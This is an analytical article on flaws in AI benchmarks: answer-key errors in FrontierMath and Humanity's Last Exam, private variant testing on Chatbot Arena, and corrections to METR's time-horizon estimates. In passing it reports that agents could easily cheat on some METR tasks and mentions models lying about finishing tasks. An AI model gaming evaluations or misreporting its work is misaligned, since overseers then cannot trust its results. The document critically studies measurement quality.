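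The hash proves only that nobody changed the test, so finding wrong answers still depends on the reviewers. PeerBench raises a reviewer's reputation when their ratings agree with the consensus. On a research-level problem, the one specialist who spots a wrong answer could therefore lose reputation for it.

Retiring tests would eventually expose their errors to everyone, but the benchmark would need a steady supply of new tests, which is expensive when a single problem can take days to solve. Models evaluated at different times would also take different tests. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that it would be extremely demanding to use the fairest arrangement, in which all models take the same new test at once and nobody uses it again.

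### How far to trust Epoch AI

Epoch AI has become much more open since January 2025. Its FrontierMath pages disclose OpenAI's funding, and its reports on new OpenAI records give the results on held-out problems separately. When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%. It announced the errors in FrontierMath before it finished correcting them, and kept the old version's page online. There is no sign that the errors or the corrections favoured OpenAI. The wrong answers lowered OpenAI's scores too, and an Anthropic model came first on the corrected version.

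The critics' main objection still stands, because OpenAI owns the Tiers 1–3 problems and has most of the solutions, and nobody outside the company can check what it does with them. Even if Epoch AI discloses this arrangement, it can't verify that OpenAI keeps its promise.

Epoch AI's newer mathematics benchmarks avoid the problem by using questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. *AI in math* lists another benchmark, from September 2026, of 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. There is no answer key to leak or to get wrong, although an error in translating a question into computer-readable form could still spoil it. But such problems are a poor way to compare models that can't solve any of them.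 GPT-5.4 Pro, which set records on both parts of the original FrontierMath, solved none in the first collection.

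## Humanity's Last Exam and the rewards for making a benchmark hard

Errors in FrontierMath's answer key went unnoticed while models still failed most of its problems. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time failed. The benchmark has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. CAIS, the nonprofit that later patched the leaks in SWE-bench Pro, built it with Scale AI and released it in January 2025. Outsiders have since found wrong or contradicted answers for 16% to 30% of the questions they checked, depending on the subject and the method.

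### Prizes, co-authorship and five minutes of review

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question also became a co-author of the paper.

Contributors supplied an answer and an explanation with each question. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 then attempted the question, as did two other OpenAI models if it had no image. GPT-4o compared the responses with the contributor's answer. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

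The questions then went to human reviewers with graduate degrees, whom Scale AI recruited through its Outlier platform. Reviewers were supposed to check that the answer made sense, but could skip this if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes. The scoring guide mostly covered difficulty and the need for revisions, although reviewers could mark a question "Unsure" if they doubted its answer. After one to three of these reviews, organisers and selected reviewers made the final selection of 2,700 public questions and a private set. They later cut the public set to 2,500, following error reports from outsiders and a check for answers that were easy to find online.

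For a difficult question, the contributor may have been the only person who had ever worked out the answer.

### What the failure rule selects

The failure rule treats a question with a wrong answer key the same way as a hard one. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a question, and 50 of the answers (5%) are wrong. Models fail all 50 of those questions and 20% of the 950 sound ones, which is another 190. Of the 240 questions that pass the filter, 50 have wrong answers, or 21%. In general, if e is the share of wrong answers in the pool and f is the share of sound questions that models fail,

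share of wrong answers after the filter = e / ( e + (1 − e) × f )

Changing only f gives these results:

| Sound questions that models fail | Wrong answers before the filter | Wrong answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 5% | 34% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% |

The rule lets in more errors as models improve, so a team using it to build a benchmark with today's models would need much more careful review than HLE had.

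About 19% of the logged attempts at HLE passed the filter, slightly fewer than the 24% in the example. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer and models failed them all, 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 27%, would have had wrong answers. This estimate is rough because Phan and colleagues don't report the error rate before the filter, contributors may have submitted several versions of one question, and a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the contributor.

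The filter also favours badly presented questions. According to the reviewers' instructions, models often get a question right once its formulas are formatted better or its image is converted to text. GPT-4o also sometimes marked correct responses as wrong, so reviewers had to check that the models had really failed.

The rule also affects comparisons between models. On the text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8% at release and o3-mini scored 13.4%. But the organisers had used o1, and not o3-mini, to filter the questions, so they had already removed most of those o1 could answer. Some of o3-mini's lead probably comes from this. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

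### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, audited HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own agent, Crow, and independent experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure for the contradicted answers and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

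If the 321 questions are treated as a sample of what HLE's process produces, the 95% confidence interval for the 29% figure is about 24% to 34%. The disputed fifth of the questions adds more uncertainty than sampling does, because counting them all as faulty would raise the total to about half. Published papers can also be wrong, and an agent can misread them. FutureHouse also had something to gain, because the audit showed off its agent and because two of the four people credited with the audit had worked on LAB-Bench, an older biology benchmark.

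HLE's organisers replied in later versions of their paper, including the one that Nature published as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They had recruited students from top American universities to solve samples of the questions in full, and let the original contributors respond to any objection. After two rounds, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%. It rose to 25% when a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule the organisers consider close to FutureHouse's method.

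The 15.4% figure is imprecise. The preprint gives the size of each audit sample as 300 questions, and the Nature version gives 200. Neither size produces exactly 15.4% (46 of 300 is 15.3% and 31 of 200 is 15.5%), so the organisers must have made an adjustment they don't describe. With samples of this size, the confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 20%.

The organisers have a good argument for using several reviewers, since in some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. The organisers also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that every answer is unambiguous and easy to verify. Letting contributors defend their answers can correct a reviewer's mistake, but it also lets people with a prize or co-authorship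 at stake influence the decision.

### Corrected versions

The largest correction so far came from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), outside experts judged the question, answer and explanation of all 2,500 items, and several leading models attempted each item eight times. Staff experts then approved 668 items unchanged. For items that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the staff experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items and left 689 whose validity the team couldn't settle.

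Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which isn't used in grading, so not every revision corrected a wrong answer. The models' scores can be used to estimate the share of questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole text-only set and 38.04 points on those changed questions. If its score on all the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

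Some of the revisions are debatable. One computer science question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft words that the main model then accepts or rejects. The question is what share of the draft the main model should accept if it also writes the draft. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, because in theory the model gives each word the same probability in both roles. An engineer who ran the test might well see a figure just below 1, and HLE's organisers had wanted questions based on that kind of experience.

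Disagreements between the models and the answer key also helped direct the experts' attention. They were therefore more likely to notice an error in the key when a model's correct answer had been marked wrong than when a model's mistake had been marked right, so the gains may be somewhat too large. The paper also contains slips. The text gives DeepSeek-V3.2's overall gain as 10.79 points but the table gives 11.50, and the table lists identical original scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and one of the Qwen models. Alibaba doesn't seem to have favoured its own products, however, since that Qwen model gained 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

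The corrections left the order of the models unchanged but narrowed some of the gaps. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. The corrections also weaken one of HLE's original findings, that models are badly overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28, so in many cases its confidence had been justified.

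Errors remained in the official version after that. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, closely reviewed 99 HLE questions and found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible answer. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One question, about metal fatigue, requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it is marked wrong.

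### The highest score a model could earn

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest HLE score, 65.0%, in the table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A model released since may have scored higher. If 15.4% of HLE's listed answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly would score about 84.6%, and Fable 5.1 has already solved about 77% of the questions whose listed answers are right.

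Using the 26% from HLE-Verified instead would lower the ceiling to 74% and raise Fable 5.1's share of the sound questions to 88%. The true ceiling is probably a few points higher, because the models Zhai and colleagues tested scored 8% to 20% on the changed questions before the corrections. Either way, the room for improvement is much smaller than the 35 points between 65% and 100%.

A score well above the ceiling would be suspicious, because the questions and answers are public and a model could have learned the wrong answers in training. The organisers keep the private set to detect this kind of problem.

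The organisers have promised an updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach what they call the "noise ceiling".

### Who gains from a hard benchmark

Phan and colleagues credit the prizes and the offer of co-authorship with attracting qualified experts. To earn either, a contributor had to write a question that the models failed to answer and that satisfied reviewers, who might spend five minutes on it. The first audit listed submissions from people with low acceptance rates among the common kinds of imprecise question, which suggests that the rewards also attracted careless submissions. But contributors had to attach their name and institution to each question, which gave them a reason to be careful.

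The organisers also treated low scores as a selling point. A chart near the start of the preprint compares HLE with older benchmarks, and its caption presents the models' low accuracy as "demonstrating its effectiveness", but errors in the answer key also lower accuracy. The preprint called HLE the final benchmark of its kind, but the Nature version dropped that claim and the dramatic title.

It is much less certain that low scores helped the paper get into Nature or win citations. Two contributors expressed surprise at the publication, one in Economist Writing Every Day's *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature* and the other in the title of a personal page, *Humanity's Last Exam has been Published on Nature. An Unexpected Consortium Authorship*, so they evidently didn't write their questions with Nature in mind. The journal has published the peer reviewers' reports, so anyone can check whether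 the reviewers valued the difficulty. Showing a general effect on citations would require comparing otherwise similar benchmarks that had different scores at release.

The idea that researchers gain little from cleaning old data is also partly conjecture. Zhai and colleagues observe that researchers give less attention to checking a benchmark after release than to building it, but they offer no figures. HLE's organisers gave some credit for corrections, through a bug bounty and by letting people become co-authors if they helped refine the data. Still, the two largest outside corrections came from organisations with their own reasons to make them, since FutureHouse had an agent to demonstrate and Alibaba had models to measure.

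The Nature article declares no competing interests. But Scale AI sells data to AI developers, and the contributors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose models HLE tests.

### The case for hard questions

The organisers built HLE because older tests had stopped being useful. Leading models scored more than 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects, which left little room to tell them apart. HLE leaves more room, with GPT-4o scoring 2.7% at release and the best score reaching 65.0% by September 2026. Wrong reference answers can't explain such a large rise, and correcting them didn't change the ranking in Alibaba's tests. HLE has worked well for tracking broad progress despite its errors. Those errors matter more for small gaps between models, for claims about overconfidence, and as scores approach the ceiling.

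Hard questions also take a long time to check, and few reviewers could solve one in a five-minute review. The organisers could have kept the benchmark difficult by keeping the failure rule, and then had a second expert solve each surviving question without seeing the contributor's answer, much as Scale later did when it repaired SWE-bench Pro. The $500,000 prize pool would have paid for about $185 of checking for each of HLE's 2,700 original public questions.

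## Chatbot Arena and the private testing of model variants

Visitors to Chatbot Arena decide which answers are better, so the site has no answer key that could contain errors. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and other universities launched it in May 2023, and it became the best-known public ranking of chat models. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. In April 2025, critics reported that a few developers had privately tested many variants of their models on the site and could choose which one to release after seeing the scores.

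### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two models labelled A and B, and clicks one of four buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor has chosen. The site picks the two models, so visitors can't simply vote for a favourite.

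A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model one score and chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. On Arena's scale, the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((Rj − Ri) / 400) )

where Ri and Rj are their scores. If one model has 1417 points and another has 1317, the exponent is −0.25, and the first should win 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 64%, of their battles. A 10-point lead is worth much less, at 51.4%. The method can also compare models that have never met, through opponents they have in common. Arena publishes confidence intervals with the scores and shows models as tied when the intervals don't separate them.

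### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's operator publicly rebuked Meta, which had just released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's launch announcement had advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The operator wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes both statements.

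The ranked model was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, but the version released to the public was Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. The public version did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the operator tested it, according to AiNews. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a social media post listing it in 32nd place.

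The operator also released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this one was "optimized for conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta used the score to promote a model that hadn't earned it. The site's operator was partly responsible too. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site in May 2024, had promised in its policy that month to rank only models the public could use.

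### What Cohere's researchers found

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site. They had begun asking questions when Cohere's open model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals. Their co-authors come from universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the site.

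Private models appear in battles under codenames. To identify them, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. They then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The operator discards votes after a model reveals its identity, so their votes shouldn't have affected the ranking. They counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images.

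A model's description of itself is weak evidence of who made it, because several of the operator's own experimental models replied that they were ChatGPT. Some attributions may therefore be wrong, but the operator didn't dispute the count for Meta in its published reply. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it to "one provider".

Battles also supply developers with data. If a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer receives every prompt visitors send it. Developers whose models ran elsewhere could ask for only 20% of the data on their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Private variants also bring in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

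The operator showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, a Google model and an OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of the sampled battles, whereas the startup Reka's peak was 3.3%. This tenfold gap is too large to be chance, but comparing peaks exaggerates the difference, because a developer with more models has more chances of a high peak. OpenAI's peak was 34 of 100 battles on 28 February, just after the launch of GPT-4.5, when a new model needs votes. Google's was 52 of 152 battles, for a private model called "enigma".

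Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the operator listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps the score it earned under old conditions. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a retired model that was good at Russian, for example, may deserve a higher score than it has.

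To test whether the data is useful, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, differing only in the share of training data that came from Arena battles. They then used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
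| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the academic test MMLU fell slightly. A model trained on Arena data evidently learns something specific to Arena's prompts. A large developer could gain less, since it already has plenty of conversations from its own products, but it also has more Arena data than Cohere could use.

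### The best of 27

Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of a model. The copies have the same true score, but their measured scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of σ. Each copy is as likely to score too high as too low, so the highest of 10 scores is almost always too high. On average, the best of 10 exceeds the true score by about 1.5σ, and the best of 27 by about 2.0σ.

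For a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues calculate that σ is about 347/√n, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 12.7 points too high, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 51.8% against an identical model. Even an error this small can change a model's rank, because scores on the leaderboard are close together. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

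Developers normally test variants that really do differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an example, the measured scores will have one of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21. The best measured score is then further above the average variant, but most of the difference is genuine:

| Variants tested | Identical copies: gain, all from luck | Differing variants: total gain | Part of that gain from luck |
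|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 32.3 | 2.9 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 41.9 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 47.2 | 4.3 |

When the variants differ, the published score is only slightly too high for the released model, and Arena's visitors do prefer that model to most of the others. But a rival that submits one variant can't choose the best of several, and can rank lower even if its models are better on average. Choosing by score also favours whatever visitors like, which in Llama 4's case apparently included emoticons. OpenAI made a milder form of the same selection when it reported the best of six effort levels for GPT-6 Astra, and it disclosed this.

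### The operator's reply

Arena disputed six of the claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It was right to dispute the largest figure, a gain of 100 points or more from private testing, because the researchers got it from a simulation in which they chose how much the variants differed. The simulation couldn't show what happens on the site. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Arena put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14.3 points for identical copies, so Arena's estimate seems to measure only luck. Arena counts the rest of any gain as real improvement and argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

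It was also right that the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had overlapping confidence intervals, and their 17-point gap is about what chance would produce. But this supports the critics, who argued that a developer could keep the luckier copy. In a second test, two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is more than twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the variants.

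Arena objected that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with no human votes. The 112% improvement that Singh and colleagues report is indeed a relative gain in win rate on that test, and is weak evidence of how many places a model would climb on the leaderboard. Arena also rejected a claim that open models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share at 40.9%. This disagreement was mostly about definitions. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%.

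Arena's defence of its policy is weaker. It denied that the policy was secret, pointing to rules for testing unreleased models that it had published in March 2024. Those rules allowed a developer to test a model anonymously, get the result privately and withdraw the model. They did not mention testing several variants at once, but Arena promised in the same reply to add this to them.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But at least some of those were part of the researchers' experiment, and Cohere had tested none before the experiment. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only while talking to the organisers about Aya Expanse. Neither side has shown whether other small developers knew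 they could ask. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often and said this improves the site for visitors.

The central criticism still holds after the operator's first response. The operator said developers can't report only their highest score, because it publishes the score of whichever model they release. Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of variants, see the scores, and release the one that scored highest. Publishing the hidden scores would also help readers judge how consistently a company builds good models.

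### New rules and missing votes

LMArena has since tightened its rules but still allows private testing. Under its September policy (LMArena, 2025), a score that includes votes from before a model's release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. How much this helps depends on whether the old votes still count. If 27 identical copies of a model received 2,000 votes each, the best would score about 15.5 points too high. Another 2,000 votes for that copy would halve this bias if LMArena pooled them with the old votes, and would eliminate it if only the new votes counted.

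Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, covers cases like Llama 4. A developer that gets a score through early access on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, one of the changes Singh and colleagues had requested.

Arena hasn't adopted the two main recommendations of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which were to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. A later version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several variants and private results. It reserves at least 20% of battles for public models only, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Arena says it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores,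 but reweighting doesn't even out how many prompts each developer receives.

In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised that from 1 July it would publish every vote behind the leaderboard, with the names of the models, which seemed to mean that outsiders could recompute the whole ranking. By 8 September, LMArena had replaced that promise with an offer of "a fraction of the data". It uses the same phrase in the 2026 versions but still claims that anyone can audit the leaderboard.

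The ranking code is public, so an outsider can run it on the released votes and check that the method works as described, but this isn't enough to reproduce the current scores. If Arena released 20% of its votes, the share it promised in 2024, a model with 3,000 votes would have only 600 in the public data. The standard error of its score would rise from 6 points to 14, which is too large to confirm the order of closely ranked models. The released data that Singh and colleagues studied also left out private battles, so they had to collect their own data to count the variants.

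### Free votes and paying developers

In 2024, LMSYS wrote that it was funded only by gifts of money and computing credits, with "no strings attached". *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the ranking method, acknowledges support from Google and Microsoft, among others. According to The Next Web (2026), the project became a company in April 2025. It raised $100 million the following month, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*.

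LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. In January 2026 it announced another $150 million in funding and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with (LMArena, 2026). Its annualised revenue passed $30 million in December 2025 and reached $100 million by June 2026. Later in 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*.

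Developers therefore provide Arena with both revenue and unreleased models that attract visitors. Generous rules on private testing help Arena keep these developers. But Arena also depends on its unpaid visitors, who had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026. If they stopped trusting the ranking, they might stop voting, and Arena would have little to sell developers. Arena therefore has more reason to act against abuses that the public can see, as it did within days over Llama 4, than to limit practices that visitors never notice.

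Singh and colleagues published their study before Arena sold anything, so it can't show whether paying affects a model's score, and they didn't claim that it does. The question matters more now that Arena also ranks models on alignment, which includes whether they take unauthorised actions or lie about finishing a task. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* quotes the company's claim to be the "neutral third party" that the world needs for this. OpenAI's models lead the preliminary alignment ranking. If Arena published all the votes behind its rankings, as it once promised, outsiders could at least check that it had counted them correctly.

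## METR's time horizons and an evaluator's corrections to its own results

Unlike Arena, the nonprofit METR publishes enough data for outsiders to recompute its best-known measure, the time horizon. At least two outsiders did so in autumn 2026. METR has also corrected its own figures. In June 2026 it gave three values for one model, ranging from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, and said none of them was robust.

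### From human time to a time horizon

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle by how long they take a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length refers to the person's working time, not the model's. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results.

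The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. For most tasks, METR hires people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These contractors have about five years of experience on average. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + (t / h)^β )

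Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success is a logistic function of the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from four hours to eight.

Suppose an agent passes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has β = 1 and a horizon h of 2 hours, since 1 / (1 + 0.5/2) is 80% and 1 / (1 + 8/2) is 20%. The horizon is two hours even though none of the tasks was two hours long. If the agent had passed a third of the eight-hour tasks, the horizon would be about 3 hours 10 minutes.

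The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 30 minutes in the first example. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

Even the 50% time horizon averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

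### What an outsider can recompute

To recompute a horizon, an outsider needs the human times, the agent's results and the analysis code. To repeat the whole evaluation, they also need the tasks.

| Needed | What METR publishes |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 34 of 228, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks |
| Human times | The time for each task, but not enough about who attempted which task |
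| Agents' results | Yes |
| Analysis code | Yes |

METR keeps the other 194 tasks private, which helps protect them against contamination. Outsiders can therefore check METR's arithmetic but have to trust its decisions about which attempts passed.

The two outside checks found different weaknesses. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the easier increase happened between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably overstates progress in those years.

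The other check concerned the times humans take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these times and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

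If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error in the human times changed with task length. For example, if METR's best contractors took the hardest tasks, the times for the longest tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

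### New tasks in January, a mistake in March

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original set of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat. The new set changed the scores of old and new models in opposite directions:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
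|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (original version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It changed its evaluation software at the same time. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new ones, using both versions of the software. The software made little difference on the new tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide this kind of comparison when they changed methods between releases.

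Horizons from the two versions still aren't directly comparable. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models measured on both and found that if one model's horizon was twice another's on the old tasks, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new ones. Joining old and new results into one line therefore adds some growth that comes only from the change of tasks.

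METR corrected a plain mistake on 3 March. Its code was supposed to choose the curve that best fitted the results, but it also subtracted a penalty that increased with β². Such penalties, called regularization, are commonly used to keep a model from fitting noise, but this one made every curve too shallow.

A shallow curve gives too long a horizon for a strong model, because nearly all the tasks are shorter than the horizon and few longer ones constrain the curve. Suppose a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks. The curve reaches 50% at 8 hours with β = 1 and at 9.3 hours, 17% longer, with β = 0.9. For weak models, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so a shallow curve gives too short a horizon. Correcting the error lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours, the value Aigazine had reported, to 11 hours 59 minutes.

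In a post later that month, METR (2026) acknowledged that one clear mistake raises the possibility of others. The researcher who wrote it tried many alternatives, most of which shortened Opus 4.6's horizon further:

| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 h |
| Adjusting for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
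| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is counterintuitive because better results shorten the horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a shallow curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

Opus 4.6's drop on private tasks came almost entirely from leaving out the RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. METR's explanation, that a few tasks can have a large effect, is plausible. Contamination could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 is good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5% to 10%.

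All the values in the table lie inside METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 to 66 hours. But as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, most readers see the dot on the chart and not the interval, which appears only when they hover over the dot.

### Too few long tasks, and what people cost

Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But only five of those 31 have measured human times, down from six before, and METR relied on estimates for the other 26. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. Since adding an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

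The estimates are also rough. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for one person's measured time. A task can appear among the longest because it is long or because someone guessed too high, so the longest times are more likely to be overestimates. This tends to make the best models' horizons too long.

Paying people to complete each of the 26 unmeasured tasks three times would narrow the error from a factor of about 2.7 to 1.8. In a different study, METR valued skilled work at $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, one eight-hour attempt at each task would cost $31,200 in total, not much more than the $26,098 that ARC Prize spent on one run of GPT-6 Astra. The real cost would be higher, because some tasks are much longer than eight hours and some attempts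 fail.

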